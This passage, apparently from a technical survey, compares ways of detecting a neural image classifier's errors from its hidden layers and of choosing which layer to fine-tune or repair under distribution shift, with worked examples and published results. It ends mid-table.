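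A monitor can't know which probe is right, but it can measure how much they disagree with the output. Kaya and colleagues add up the differences between the final probabilities and those of each probe:

confusion(x) = Σᵢ ‖p_final(x) − pᵢ(x)‖₁

If the output gives 0.9 to class 5 and 0.1 to class 6, and a probe gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the probe adds 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 to the confusion score. Kaya and colleagues then rescale the scores by their mean and standard deviation on the training images. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the average score was −0.29 for correct answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of the errors had a lower confusion score than the average correct answer. The network's confidence separated errors from correct answers less well, since 24% of the errors had higher confidence than the average correct answer.

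The probes can also show where in the network a fault takes effect, which the final answers alone can't show. Kaya and colleagues tested a VGG-16 deliberately trained to label any image with a certain small mark as a dog. On marked images, the fourth probe was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76% and the sixth 38%, while the network itself was right only 12% of the time. The fault therefore acts mostly in the last quarter of the computation.

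### SelfChecker's vote among layers

Neural networks often assign high probability to wrong answers. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues found in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) that 75% of VGG-16's wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had a probability above 70%. Their monitor, SelfChecker, compares each answer with the class predicted from the network's hidden layers.

SelfChecker doesn't train probes. It estimates the distribution of each class's training images at each layer, then finds the class that a new image fits best. The technique, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every training activation and averages the curves. For one neuron with activation a, and m training images of 5 with activations a₁ to aₘ, the density is

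f(a) = (1/mh) Σⱼ K((a − aⱼ) / h)

K is the bell curve and h sets its width, so the density is high where many 5s lie close together. SelfChecker uses whole activation vectors, except for neurons that hardly vary. In the invented digit classifier, five hidden layers and ten digits give 50 densities for each image. At each layer, the inferred class is the digit with the highest density.

The selected layers then vote. If at least as many of them disagree with the network's answer as agree with it, SelfChecker suspects an error. Suppose the network answers 5 for two images, one of them a misread 6, and the layers infer these classes:

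| Image | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 6 misread as 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| a correctly read 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A vote of all five layers gets both the misread 6 and the genuine 5 right, with three votes against the wrong answer and two against the correct one. Layer h3 alone also gets both right. Layers h4 and h5 miss the error, while h1 and h2 catch it but raise a false alarm on the genuine 5. If only h3 and h4 vote, they tie on the misread 6. Xiao and colleagues' pseudocode treats a tie as an alarm, but their definition of low confidence requires a clear majority against the answer.

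SelfChecker checks this first decision with a second vote. It uses other layers, also selected on validation images, to predict a label. If that label matches the network's answer, SelfChecker cancels any alarm from the first vote. If the label differs and the first vote raised no alarm, SelfChecker raises one.

Xiao and colleagues tested ten combinations of network and image dataset. The next table gives the averages. The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP), where TP is the number of errors caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms.

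| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms on correct answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 68.07% |
| Dissector | 60.13% | 7.7% | 57.83% |
| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.0% | 59.30% |

Dissector, a tool from 2020, trains several small classifiers on inner layers, much like probes, and takes a weighted combination of their outputs. ConfidNet trains a second network on features from the original network's late layers to predict whether an answer is right. SelfChecker and Dissector caught almost the same share of errors, but Dissector raised nearly four times as many false alarms. These figures come from Dissector's competitors, who had to choose its alarm threshold because its developers had published none. They reasonably chose the value with the best F1 on validation images.

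The second vote accounts for much of SelfChecker's advantage. For ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, it removed 232 of 323 false alarms and only 26 of 402 correct ones. Without the second vote, SelfChecker caught 55.4% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 3.5%, close to Dissector's 55.0% and 3.8%. So on this network, reading the layers with class densities worked hardly better than reading them with trained classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the first vote alone was clearly better than Dissector, catching 84% of errors to Dissector's 75%, with fewer false alarms.

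Proposing the right label is much harder than noticing a wrong one. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the network's answer with SelfChecker's proposal after each alarm, accuracy rose by an average of 0.138 points on the ten-class datasets but fell by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. Kaya and colleagues' 75% is therefore an upper limit that a real monitor is unlikely to approach.

### Searching every combination of layers

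SelfChecker checks predictions with a selected set of layers rather than all of them. For each class, it takes the validation images that the network assigned to that class, tries every possible combination of layers and keeps the one with the highest F1. The layers used to check a prediction of 5 may therefore differ from those used for a 7.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether this selection matters by switching off the second vote and comparing three strategies. The results below are for VGG-16, which made 625 errors on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test images. The random strategy used as many layers for each class as the search did.

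| Layers that vote | Correct alarms | False alarms | Errors caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random selection | 280 | 482 | 44.80% | 40.37% |
| all layers | 209 | 230 | 33.44% | 39.29% |
| selected by search | 317 | 329 | 50.72% | 49.88% |

Using every layer caught the fewest errors, so adding layers doesn't automatically improve a monitor. Layers that nearly always agree with the network's answer can outvote the few that disagree with it. Slightly under half of the alarms were correct with either all layers or the selected layers, compared with 37% for random layers. The search mainly made the monitor more sensitive, and a lower voting threshold might have achieved some of that gain. The experiment supports careful selection but doesn't show that a monitor needs several layers, because none of the three strategies uses the best single layer for each class.

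The search grows quickly with the number of layers. A network with L layers has 2^L − 1 combinations, which is 255 for eight layers, 65,535 for sixteen and 1,048,575 for twenty. Twenty layers are still manageable because scoring each combination takes little computation once the inferred classes are stored. Fifty layers would give about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to try.

A shortage of errors is the more serious problem. Xiao and colleagues' eight-layer digit network had a test accuracy of 99.36%. If it does equally well on the 10,000 validation images, it makes only about 64 errors there, or roughly six for each predicted digit. Suppose each of the 255 layer combinations catches 60% of errors in the long run. Each then has a 0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7% chance of catching all six errors for a given digit, so about twelve would look perfect. Combinations that share layers make similar mistakes, so the real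 number could differ a lot, but six errors are clearly too few to rank 255 combinations.

More errors don't help if the number of layer combinations grows faster. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 made about 3,050 errors per 10,000 images, or about 30 for each of the 100 classes, with over a million combinations to compare. This selection bias may lead the search to pick poor layers when better ones exist, but it doesn't inflate the 60.56%, because Xiao and colleagues measured their final rates on separate test images.

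An engineer can reduce the risk by comparing fewer combinations of layers. Allowing only unbroken runs of layers leaves 36 options for eight layers and 210 for twenty. Using the same layers for all digits would base the choice on all 64 errors, but it would ignore any real differences between digits. This is probably still worthwhile for a network this accurate.

### Measuring surprise at one layer

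A monitor can measure how unusual an image looks at a single layer, instead of collecting votes. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced two such measures, originally for choosing good test images. Both compare the image's activations with those of training images that the network gave the same label.

Likelihood-based surprise uses the same kind of density estimate as SelfChecker:

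LSA(x) = −log f(x)

An image with a density of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a density of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. The second measure uses distances. Let a be the nearest training image to x with the same predicted class, and b the nearest training image to a with a different predicted class. Then

DSA(x) = distance from x to a / distance from a to b

Suppose the network calls an image a 5. At h3, the nearest training 5 is 2 units away, and that training image is 4 units from the nearest image of another digit, so the surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. If the nearest training 5 were 6 units away and the other distance were still 4, the surprise would be 6/4 = 1.5.

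To test the measures layer by layer, Kim and colleagues used images altered in ways that people can barely see but that make a network answer wrongly. They made these images with five published methods, including FGSM, BIM-B and C&W, and tested them on a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random altered image rates as more surprising than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows four of the eleven layers they tested, from early to late.

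| Layer | LSA, FGSM | LSA, BIM-B | LSA, C&W | DSA, FGSM | DSA, BIM-B | DSA, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first pooling | 93.31% | 78.89% | 73.48% | 80.22% | 70.94% | 82.03% |
| fourth activation | 83.31% | 86.15% | 80.42% | 81.77% | 77.94% | 84.62% |
| third pooling | 63.46% | 99.77% | 56.21% | 71.75% | 74.65% | 85.17% |
| last activation | 59.28% | 99.60% | 62.15% | 70.35% | 90.47% | 94.53% |

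The best layer depends on both the kind of image and how surprise is measured. The likelihood measure detects FGSM images best at the first pooling layer, BIM-B images at the third and C&W images at a layer in between. An engineer who tuned the monitor on BIM-B images would choose the third pooling layer and lose 30 points on FGSM images. With the distance measure, the last layer is best for BIM-B and C&W images, but an early layer is still best for FGSM images.

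Merging all layers doesn't solve this. When Kim and colleagues computed the distance measure over every neuron in the CIFAR-10 network, the best single layer scored higher for four of the five methods. For BIM-B, the score was 71.66% with all neurons and 90.47% with the last layer alone. One likely reason is that a distance over all neurons gives the most weight to large layers and layers with large activations, whether or not they help detect errors.

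In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) list sensitivity to the choice of layer as a known weakness, and they found that results can also depend on the random starting point of training. They trained the same digit classifier 100 times from different starting points and measured detection at a fixed layer. For altered images, scores for the likelihood measure ranged from 88.2% to 96.3%, while scores for the distance measure varied by only 2.3 points. A difference of one or two points between layers in a single trained network may therefore disappear after retraining. The 30-point differences on CIFAR-10 are much larger than this spread, although Weiss and colleagues measured the spread only on digits.

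These experiments separate altered images from normal ones, whether or not the network's answer was right. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, came closer to the monitor's real task. They trained four digit classifiers on one collection of handwriting and tested them on a related one. Then they sorted the test images by distance-based surprise and measured how early the wrong answers appeared. A perfect order scores 100, and a random order would score about 51 to 58 here.

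| Network | Test accuracy | Output probabilities | Surprise, last layer | Surprise, last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.74% | 94.80 | 94.26 | 92.80 |
| B | 89.66% | 91.10 | 90.99 | 87.06 |
| C | 86.14% | 89.30 | 88.98 | 89.26 |
| D | 72.90% | 87.90 | 88.13 | 87.77 |

Sorting by the spread of the output probabilities, which needs no hidden layer, worked about as well as surprise. Adding the second-last layer helped slightly in one network and made the results worse in the other three. Byun and colleagues didn't try earlier layers because the computation was too slow on their hardware. Their results also qualify the complaint about overconfident outputs, because a wrong answer can have a high probability that is still lower than those of most correct answers.

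### Monitors that watch late layers

Many monitors are designed to watch only the last hidden layers. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) justifies this choice with the explicit assumption that layers close to the output hold high-level information, and that their activations are similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes.

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor records the range of every neuron's activation over the correctly classified training images of a class. These ranges form a box. Suppose that for all training 5s, one neuron of h5 stays between 1.2 and 3.0 and another between 0 and 0.4. If the network then calls a new image 5 and the neurons give 2.0 and 0.9, the image lies outside the box and the monitor rejects the answer. In practice, they sort each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster to leave out the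 empty space between them.

They designed the monitor for images from classes that the network was never trained on, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. To test it, they trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then showed them images from every class. They compared every combination of the last three hidden layers of a digit network, with a monitor accepting an answer only if all its layers did. When the network was trained on most of the digits, the last layer alone was good enough. When it was trained on only a few, the combination found more unfamiliar images than any single layer. A plausible explanation is that a network needs few features to separate two or three digits, so its last layer may not capture what makes an unfamiliar digit different.

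A simple check on several layers can also be better than a sophisticated check on one. Henzinger and colleagues tried replacing boxes at the second-to-last layer with tighter shapes that account for the relation between each pair of neurons. Plain boxes on four layers found more unfamiliar digits with fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

The assumption about late layers is riskier for ordinary mistakes. If h5 already represents a misread 6 much like a 5, the image will fall inside the box for 5 and the monitor will accept it. A letter has a better chance of falling outside every box, since the network wasn't trained to place letters near digits. Henzinger and colleagues treat detecting ordinary misclassifications as a separate problem, so an engineer who wants to catch false 5s can't rely on their results to justify watching h5 alone.

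### One layer or several

Recent comparisons also differ on which layers best detect unfamiliar images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested several architectures without training them for the task, and most did best at the final layer. It concludes that a single intermediate layer brings at best small and inconsistent improvements. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), however, hidden layers of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 were clearly better than the output. The early layers looked especially promising when the classes stayed the same but the images looked different, as with new lighting or a new scanner.

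The two results conflict less than they seem to. The ResNet18 study picks the best hidden layer with an oracle, which uses information about which images are unfamiliar. Its figures show what a perfect choice of layer could achieve, and an engineer who has to choose in advance will usually get worse results. The type of change also matters. New handwriting or a darker scan mainly alters primitive features, while a new kind of object may differ mainly in abstract ones.

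Newer work tries to avoid the choice by using all depths together. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) treats the activations from successive layers as a signal that changes over time, and looks for patterns in it that precede a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, it separated wrong answers from correct ones with an average score of 79.0%, against 50 to 55% for methods based on confidence. This is weak evidence for reading every layer, because the average covers only three training runs and has a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at about 94% and one at 50%, no better than guessing, would produce these figures. The scores for the confidence methods are also suspiciously low, since confidence was far better than guessing in Byun and colleagues' tests.

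One layer is enough when the expected errors are all of one kind and the validation set contains many of them. For images from unknown classes, the last hidden layer is a sensible first choice if the network has learned many classes. For a known change in image quality, an early layer may be better. Inspecting several layers is worthwhile when errors arise at different depths, as in Kaya and colleagues' experiment, or when nobody can predict what kind of unusual image will arrive. Even then, two or three layers that detect different things are likely to be more useful than a vote of all twenty.

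The engineer can test whether a second layer is worth adding by comparing the two layers together with one layer alone at the same false alarm rate. Suppose monitors on h5 and h3 each catch 50% of errors with 2% false alarms. If both catch the same errors, combining them gains nothing. If they work independently, an alarm from either one catches 75% of the errors, but false alarms rise to almost 4%. The engineer should therefore lower the h5 monitor's threshold until it alone also raises almost 4% false alarms. If it then catches 65% of the errors, adding h3 catches another ten percentage points. If it catches 75%, h3 adds computation without catching more errors. The same test should include the network's output confidence, which needs no extra computation and was as good as a hidden layer on Byun and colleagues' digits.

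## Choosing the layer to repair

Even if an engineer has traced the false 5s to a few features in h3, h3 may not be the layer to change. With MODE, no one has to choose a layer because it retrains the whole network on newly selected images. Other methods change one layer or a small group and freeze the rest. For them, the best layer depends heavily on how the images that cause errors differ from the training images.

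### Kinds of distribution shift

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, sort distribution shifts by the part of the task that changes. In an input-level shift, the images look different but show the same things, as when a new scanner blurs every digit. In a feature-level shift, the classes stay the same but contain new subgroups. For example, a network trained only on 7s without a bar might be given 7s with one.

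In an output-level shift, the features stay the same but their link to the labels changes. If nearly all the training 7s were written on dark paper, the network may treat a dark background as a sign of a 7. It will then make errors when other digits appear on dark paper. A dark background is then a spurious cue, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to it in general.

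Other researchers classify shifts differently. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (OOD stands for "out of distribution"), Uselis and Oh (2025) use "subpopulation shift" for two datasets because the proportions of groups within the data change. Lee and colleagues class the same datasets as output-level. Uselis and Oh reserve "conditional shift" for cases where the probability of a label given the image changes. An engineer looking up "subpopulation shift" may therefore find advice for either of two problems, which have different best layers to change.

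### Tuning one block at a time

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on new data. Engineers often fine-tune every layer, or only the last few to keep the features the network has learned. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a single block (a group of neighbouring layers) and froze everything else, which they call surgical fine-tuning. They first trained each network on a large source dataset, then tuned it on a small labelled set of shifted images and tested it on other shifted images. The tuning sets ranged from 62 to 5,000 images, depending on the dataset.

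The main comparison covers seven tasks. CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C contain photographs degraded by noise, blur, snow and similar effects. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the new images show different subgroups of the same classes, such as other kinds of vegetable. CIFAR-Flip keeps the photographs but changes every label y to 9 − y. In Waterbirds, the network must tell water birds from land birds, and 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare in the training data.

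The next table gives accuracy on the shifted images. The last column belongs to an automatic method described below.

| Task | Shift | Before tuning | All layers | Best single block | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | input | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-C | input | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| Living-17 | feature | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | feature | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
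| CIFAR-Flip | output | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| Waterbirds | output | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | output | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Tuning only the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new subgroups, and the output layer for changed links between features and labels. Lee and colleagues picked the block using separate validation images, so the choice doesn't inflate the test scores. But the average gain over tuning everything is only 2.8 percentage points, and CIFAR-Flip contributes the most to it. That task is very easy to solve by tuning the output layer, because it only requires reversing the order of the ten outputs. On Living-17 the gain is 0.4 points, less than the standard error of 0.7 for full fine-tuning.

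The result on Living-17 was clearer with a vision transformer: tuning the third of four blocks reached 86.1%, compared with 77.3% for all layers and 72.6% for the output layer alone. Lee and colleagues also tested two datasets with natural shifts. On tissue images from a new hospital, where the lighting differs, tuning the layer closest to the input worked best, at 95.6%, and tuning the last three blocks worked worst, at 87.5%. On satellite images from a new region, where buildings have different shapes, tuning the last three blocks worked best, at 44.9%, compared with 36.0% for the first layer.

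Much of this advantage disappeared when they changed the training method. With an optimiser called AdamW, the hospital network was right 96.2% of the time before any tuning and 96.9% after tuning the best layer, so choosing the right layer could help only a little. On the satellite images, the largest network did best when all its layers were tuned (52.9%, against 52.4% for the last three blocks). The first block's lead on CIFAR-C also shrank as the number of tuning images grew, and Lee and colleagues expect tuning more layers to help when shifted data are plentiful.

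The choice mattered far more when the network had to adapt without labels. In one experiment, the network adjusted itself after each corrupted image to make its predictions for altered copies of that image more confident, and it kept the changes for the next image. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when all layers could change, but rose to 49.0% when only the first block could. Updating all layers let errors accumulate because nothing kept the later layers close to what they had learned from labelled data.

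### A proof with two layers

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a network that has one hidden layer and one numerical output:

f(x) = v · φ(Bx)

Here B holds the weights of the first layer, v holds the weights of the last, and φ replaces negative numbers by zero. Suppose a corruption turns every image x into Ax, where A is a matrix with an inverse, and the correct output stays the same. Changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ cancels the corruption exactly, because

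BA⁻¹ · Ax = Bx

Changing the last layer may not help at all. If A reverses the sign of every input, and the hidden sums Bx were all positive before, they all become negative. φ then turns each of them into 0, so a sum of 4 becomes −4 and then 0. The last layer receives only zeros, and no choice of v can recover the answer.

For an output-level shift, suppose the images stay the same but every correct output y becomes ty. Replacing v with tv corrects for this shift. But if t is −1 and all the weights in v are positive, no change to the first layer can correct for it, because the activations can't be negative and so the output can't be either.

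These proofs show that each layer can repair some shifts that the other can't, but not that real corruptions behave like A. Brightness changes roughly do, but pixelation destroys information, so it has no inverse.

Lee and colleagues also prove that tuning every layer can be worse than tuning only the first. One example is a network without φ, whose output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃). After the original training, v = 1 and the b weights are 1, 1 and 0, because x₃ was always zero. In the new data x₃ varies, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃. The engineer has only a few new images, and x₂ happens to be zero in all of them.

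| Tuned layers | v | b₁, b₂, b₃ | Output for x₁ = 1 | Output for x₂ = 1 | Output for x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| both | 1.25 | 0.8, 1, 1.6 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |

Both versions fit the new images perfectly. In the second, changing v also scales the contribution of x₂, an error that doesn't show up on any of the tuning images. Adding a few images with x₂ above zero would have corrected it, which is consistent with the finding that the advantage of tuning one block shrinks with more data.

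### Letting the gradients choose

Testing every block takes one fine-tuning run per block. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that needs only a single run. The best of the two they tried is the relative gradient norm:

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

The vector θ contains a layer's weights. The gradient g describes how small changes in those weights would affect the error on the new images, and the double bars denote a vector's length. On each pass through the data, the method rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate, or step size, by its rescaled ratio. The method does not have to freeze any layer completely.

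Suppose the invented digit classifier has to adapt to blurred scans, and the engineer rescales by dividing by the largest ratio. With a base learning rate of 0.001, three of its layers might come out like this:

| Layer | Length of g | Length of θ | RGN | Rescaled | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.0010 |
| h3 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| output | 0.2 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

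Layer h3 has the largest gradient, but h1 has the largest gradient for its size and so changes fastest.

On the seven tasks, this method did at least as well as tuning all layers equally, with an average gain of 0.8 points. That is less than a third of the best single block's gain, and the method gained nothing on Waterbirds and CelebA. The other measure compares the average of a layer's gradient with its variation, and is used to freeze layers with noisy gradients. This approach reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning. An engineer who has time for four or five short runs should probably test the blocks directly.

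### Retraining the last layer against spurious cues

For spurious cues, retraining only the last layer works well and takes less computation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first tested whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognise the object. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the network handles worst. A network trained on Waterbirds scored 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% when their backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background improved from 38.4% to 94% when the test backgrounds were made grey.

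The hidden layers had therefore learned what the birds look like, and the output layer gave the background too much weight. Suppose a bird feature is +1 for water birds and −1 for land birds, and a background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. With weights of 1 and 2, a water bird on land gets the score

1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1

and the network calls it a land bird. With weights of 2 and 0.2, the score is +1.8 and the answer is right. The features are the same in both cases.

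To find better weights, Kirichenko and colleagues discard the output layer and train a new one on a small set of examples in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. They repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the weights. They also penalize large weights, using the same kind of penalty as Wong and colleagues, to remove features that don't help. They tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets. The cues in the text datasets were negation words in MultiNLI and mentions of particular groups of people in CivilComments.

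| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The results for the worst group are about as good as those of a leading method that trains the entire network with extra weight on that group. But average accuracy fell on all four datasets, by up to five points. That average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious cue is usually right, so a network that stops using the cue has to lose some average accuracy.

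The repair needs labels for the cue as well as for the class, so the engineer must already know which cue the network wrongly relies on. It also fails if the hidden layers never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the much simpler digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new output layer couldn't identify the vehicle well.

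Retraining only the output layer helps little with corrupted images. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the output layer of an ImageNet classifier on ordinary photographs mixed with versions that had lost their natural texture. Its accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C rose from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training the entire network on the same mixture gave 45.7%. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the first block is the best one to change for such images.

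### Classifiers on earlier layers

Uselis and Oh dispute that the penultimate layer is the best source of features for shifted data. They freeze the network, train a linear probe on each hidden layer and keep the probe that does best on shifted validation images. The result, which they call an intermediate layer classifier, repairs the network by replacing all the layers above the chosen one with the probe, while leaving the chosen layer unchanged.

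The next table compares a new output layer, which reads the penultimate layer, with the best classifier on an earlier layer. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several spurious cues. All figures are worst-group accuracies for versions of ResNet.

| Dataset | Data for training the new classifier | Penultimate layer | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | balanced | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | balanced | 88.6% | 89.7% |
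| MultiCelebA | balanced | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| Waterbirds | original training data | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | original training data | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | original training data | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Most of the disagreement with Kirichenko and colleagues comes from the data used to train the new classifier. When that data is balanced, the penultimate layer and the earlier layer perform almost equally on the two datasets that both papers tested. The earlier layer has a modest advantage only on MultiCelebA, so the penultimate layer may lose useful information when there are several cues. The differences are large when the new classifier learns from the original, unbalanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues don't recommend this, and they found that reusing the training data worked worse than using separate data.

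The second half of the table is less useful in practice because Uselis and Oh used labelled shifted images to choose the layer, though they trained the classifiers without them. An engineer who has such images can also train on them. On Waterbirds, training a new output layer on a balanced set of these images gives 92.9%, while using them only to choose a layer gives 87.1%. On CelebA, the figures are 88.6% and 82.0%.

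Using earlier layers helps more when balanced images are scarce. With at most 3% of the balanced data for training, they outperformed the penultimate layer by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. The advantage also depends on the architecture. With plenty of shifted data, the best earlier layer of a ResNet was 6.3 points better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 points better on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. For vision transformers, it was 1.3 points better on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points worse on CIFAR-100. These four figures are upper limits because Uselis and Oh used the test images to choose the layer.

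To explain the results, they measured how far each layer moves new images of a group away from the training images of the same group:

sensitivity = |1 − d(training, test) / d(training, training)|

Here d is the mean squared distance between pairs of images in the layer's activation space. If d is 8 between training images of blond men, and 12 between those images and test images of blond men, the sensitivity is |1 − 12/8| = 0.5. Sensitivity was low for all groups in the middle layers but high for rare groups in the penultimate layer. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layers may have memorised the few training images from these groups. If so, a new classifier trained on the same images would learn from activations that differ from those of new images of blond men.

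The best results on the three datasets came from the fifth to the seventh of eight hidden layers, by Uselis and Oh's count, so the "earlier" layers were still fairly late. For CelebA without balanced training data, the fifth did best. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that the output layer was the best part to change, because the methods differ. When Lee and colleagues tuned a middle block, its new features still had to pass through an old output layer that favoured the wrong cue, whereas Uselis and Oh removed that output layer. A layer can therefore be a good place to attach a new classifier even if it is a poor place to change weights.

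### Repair by solving equations

The methods so far adjust weights by further training. *NNrepair* instead calculates small changes to a few weights to fix known errors while keeping known correct answers correct. For the output layer, the true label provides the target, because the right class must score higher than all the others. A hidden layer has no such target, because the labels don't specify what a neuron in h5 should do for a particular 6.

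*NNrepair* uses activation patterns. A pattern lists which neurons are on (above zero) and which are off for many correctly classified images of one class. For a misclassified image, the tool marks the neurons that break the pattern of its true class as suspicious. It then picks those neurons' incoming weights that carry larger values on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, and uses a constraint solver to find changes that restore the pattern.

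The paper's own small example has two hidden layers of two neurons each and outputs for the classes 0 and 1. In the second hidden layer, correctly classified inputs of class 0 leave the first neuron off and the second on. One input of class 0 turns both on, and the network answers 1. The first neuron receives 2.5 and 2.75 from the layer below, so its sum is

2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875

The second weight has to fall from −1.5 to about −1.82 or lower to switch the neuron off. The solver returns −1.9, which makes the sum −0.225, and the network outputs 0. The network's outputs are still correct for the inputs it handled correctly before.

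Another input has the correct pattern for class 1, but the network still classifies it as 0. Since every neuron matches the pattern, there is nothing to repair in the hidden layer, so *NNrepair* changes one output weight from 1.5 to 1.6. This raises the score for class 1 from 5.62 to 5.95, just above the 5.91 for class 0. An engineer could use the same check to choose between the two layers, but a pattern records only whether each neuron is on or off, so an activation of 0.1 matches as well as an activation of 10.

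The tool calculates a separate repair for each class and then combines them. The next table gives the best change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the test images that each repair was meant to improve.

| Network | Errors to repair | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, weaker network | ordinary | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| digits, better network | ordinary | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| digits | hidden trigger | +1.81 | +45.56 |
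| digits | adversarial images | +3.87 | +10.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | hidden trigger | +0.81 | +3.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial images | +0.34 | +0.27 |

The trigger is a white square in a corner of the image, planted in the training data to make the network answer 7, or "horse" for CIFAR-10. Adversarial images contain small changes designed to cause errors. Repairing the output layer raised accuracy on digits with the trigger from 10.38% to 55.94% but lowered it on normal digits by 3.11 points. The advantage of a late repair fits Kaya and colleagues' finding that a similar mark took effect mostly in the last quarter of a network.

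The results on ordinary errors provide little evidence about which layer to repair. In a test set of 10,000 images, a gain of 0.20 percentage points is 20 images, and a gain of 0.02 is two. *NNrepair* also reports the best of several ways of combining the repairs, chosen on the test set. The two repairs used different numbers of images and weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer. The "intermediate" layer is the penultimate one in every network, so the paper provides no evidence about layers further from the output.

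*ArchRepair*, by Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), repairs a whole block of the network. It looks for a vulnerable block by combining the neurons' responses to failing inputs with the gradients of their weights. It then searches for a better internal structure for that block while adjusting the weights. Because this changes the network's design, it goes beyond fixing what Ma and colleagues call a training bug. If the repair succeeds, the engineer can't tell whether the old weights were wrong or the old structure was too limited.

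### When a later layer compensates

It is tempting to conclude that an error arose in whichever layer is best to tune. A small example shows why this fails. Take a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output:

h = max(0, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), y = v × h

In the undamaged network, b₁ = b₂ = 2 and v = 3. A fault in the first layer halves both b weights, which halves the output for every input. Doubling v to 6 corrects every output, so an engineer who tuned only the last layer would reach perfect accuracy and might wrongly blame v.

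If the fault halves only b₁, repairing the last layer can no longer fix every error, but this may not show up on a narrow set of test inputs.

| Network | Output for x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| sound | 12 | 18 |
| b₁ halved | 6 | 15 |
| b₁ restored | 12 | 18 |
| b₁ still halved, v raised to 6 | 12 | 30 |

If all the repair images resemble the first input, tuning either layer appears to work equally well. On the second input, the new v makes the output far too high, which reveals the compensation. Testing a repair on images the network already handled correctly therefore helps check both the diagnosis and the repair.

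Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so they knew where the damage was, and then tuned each part in turn. The table gives the accuracy after tuning.

| Tuned part | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
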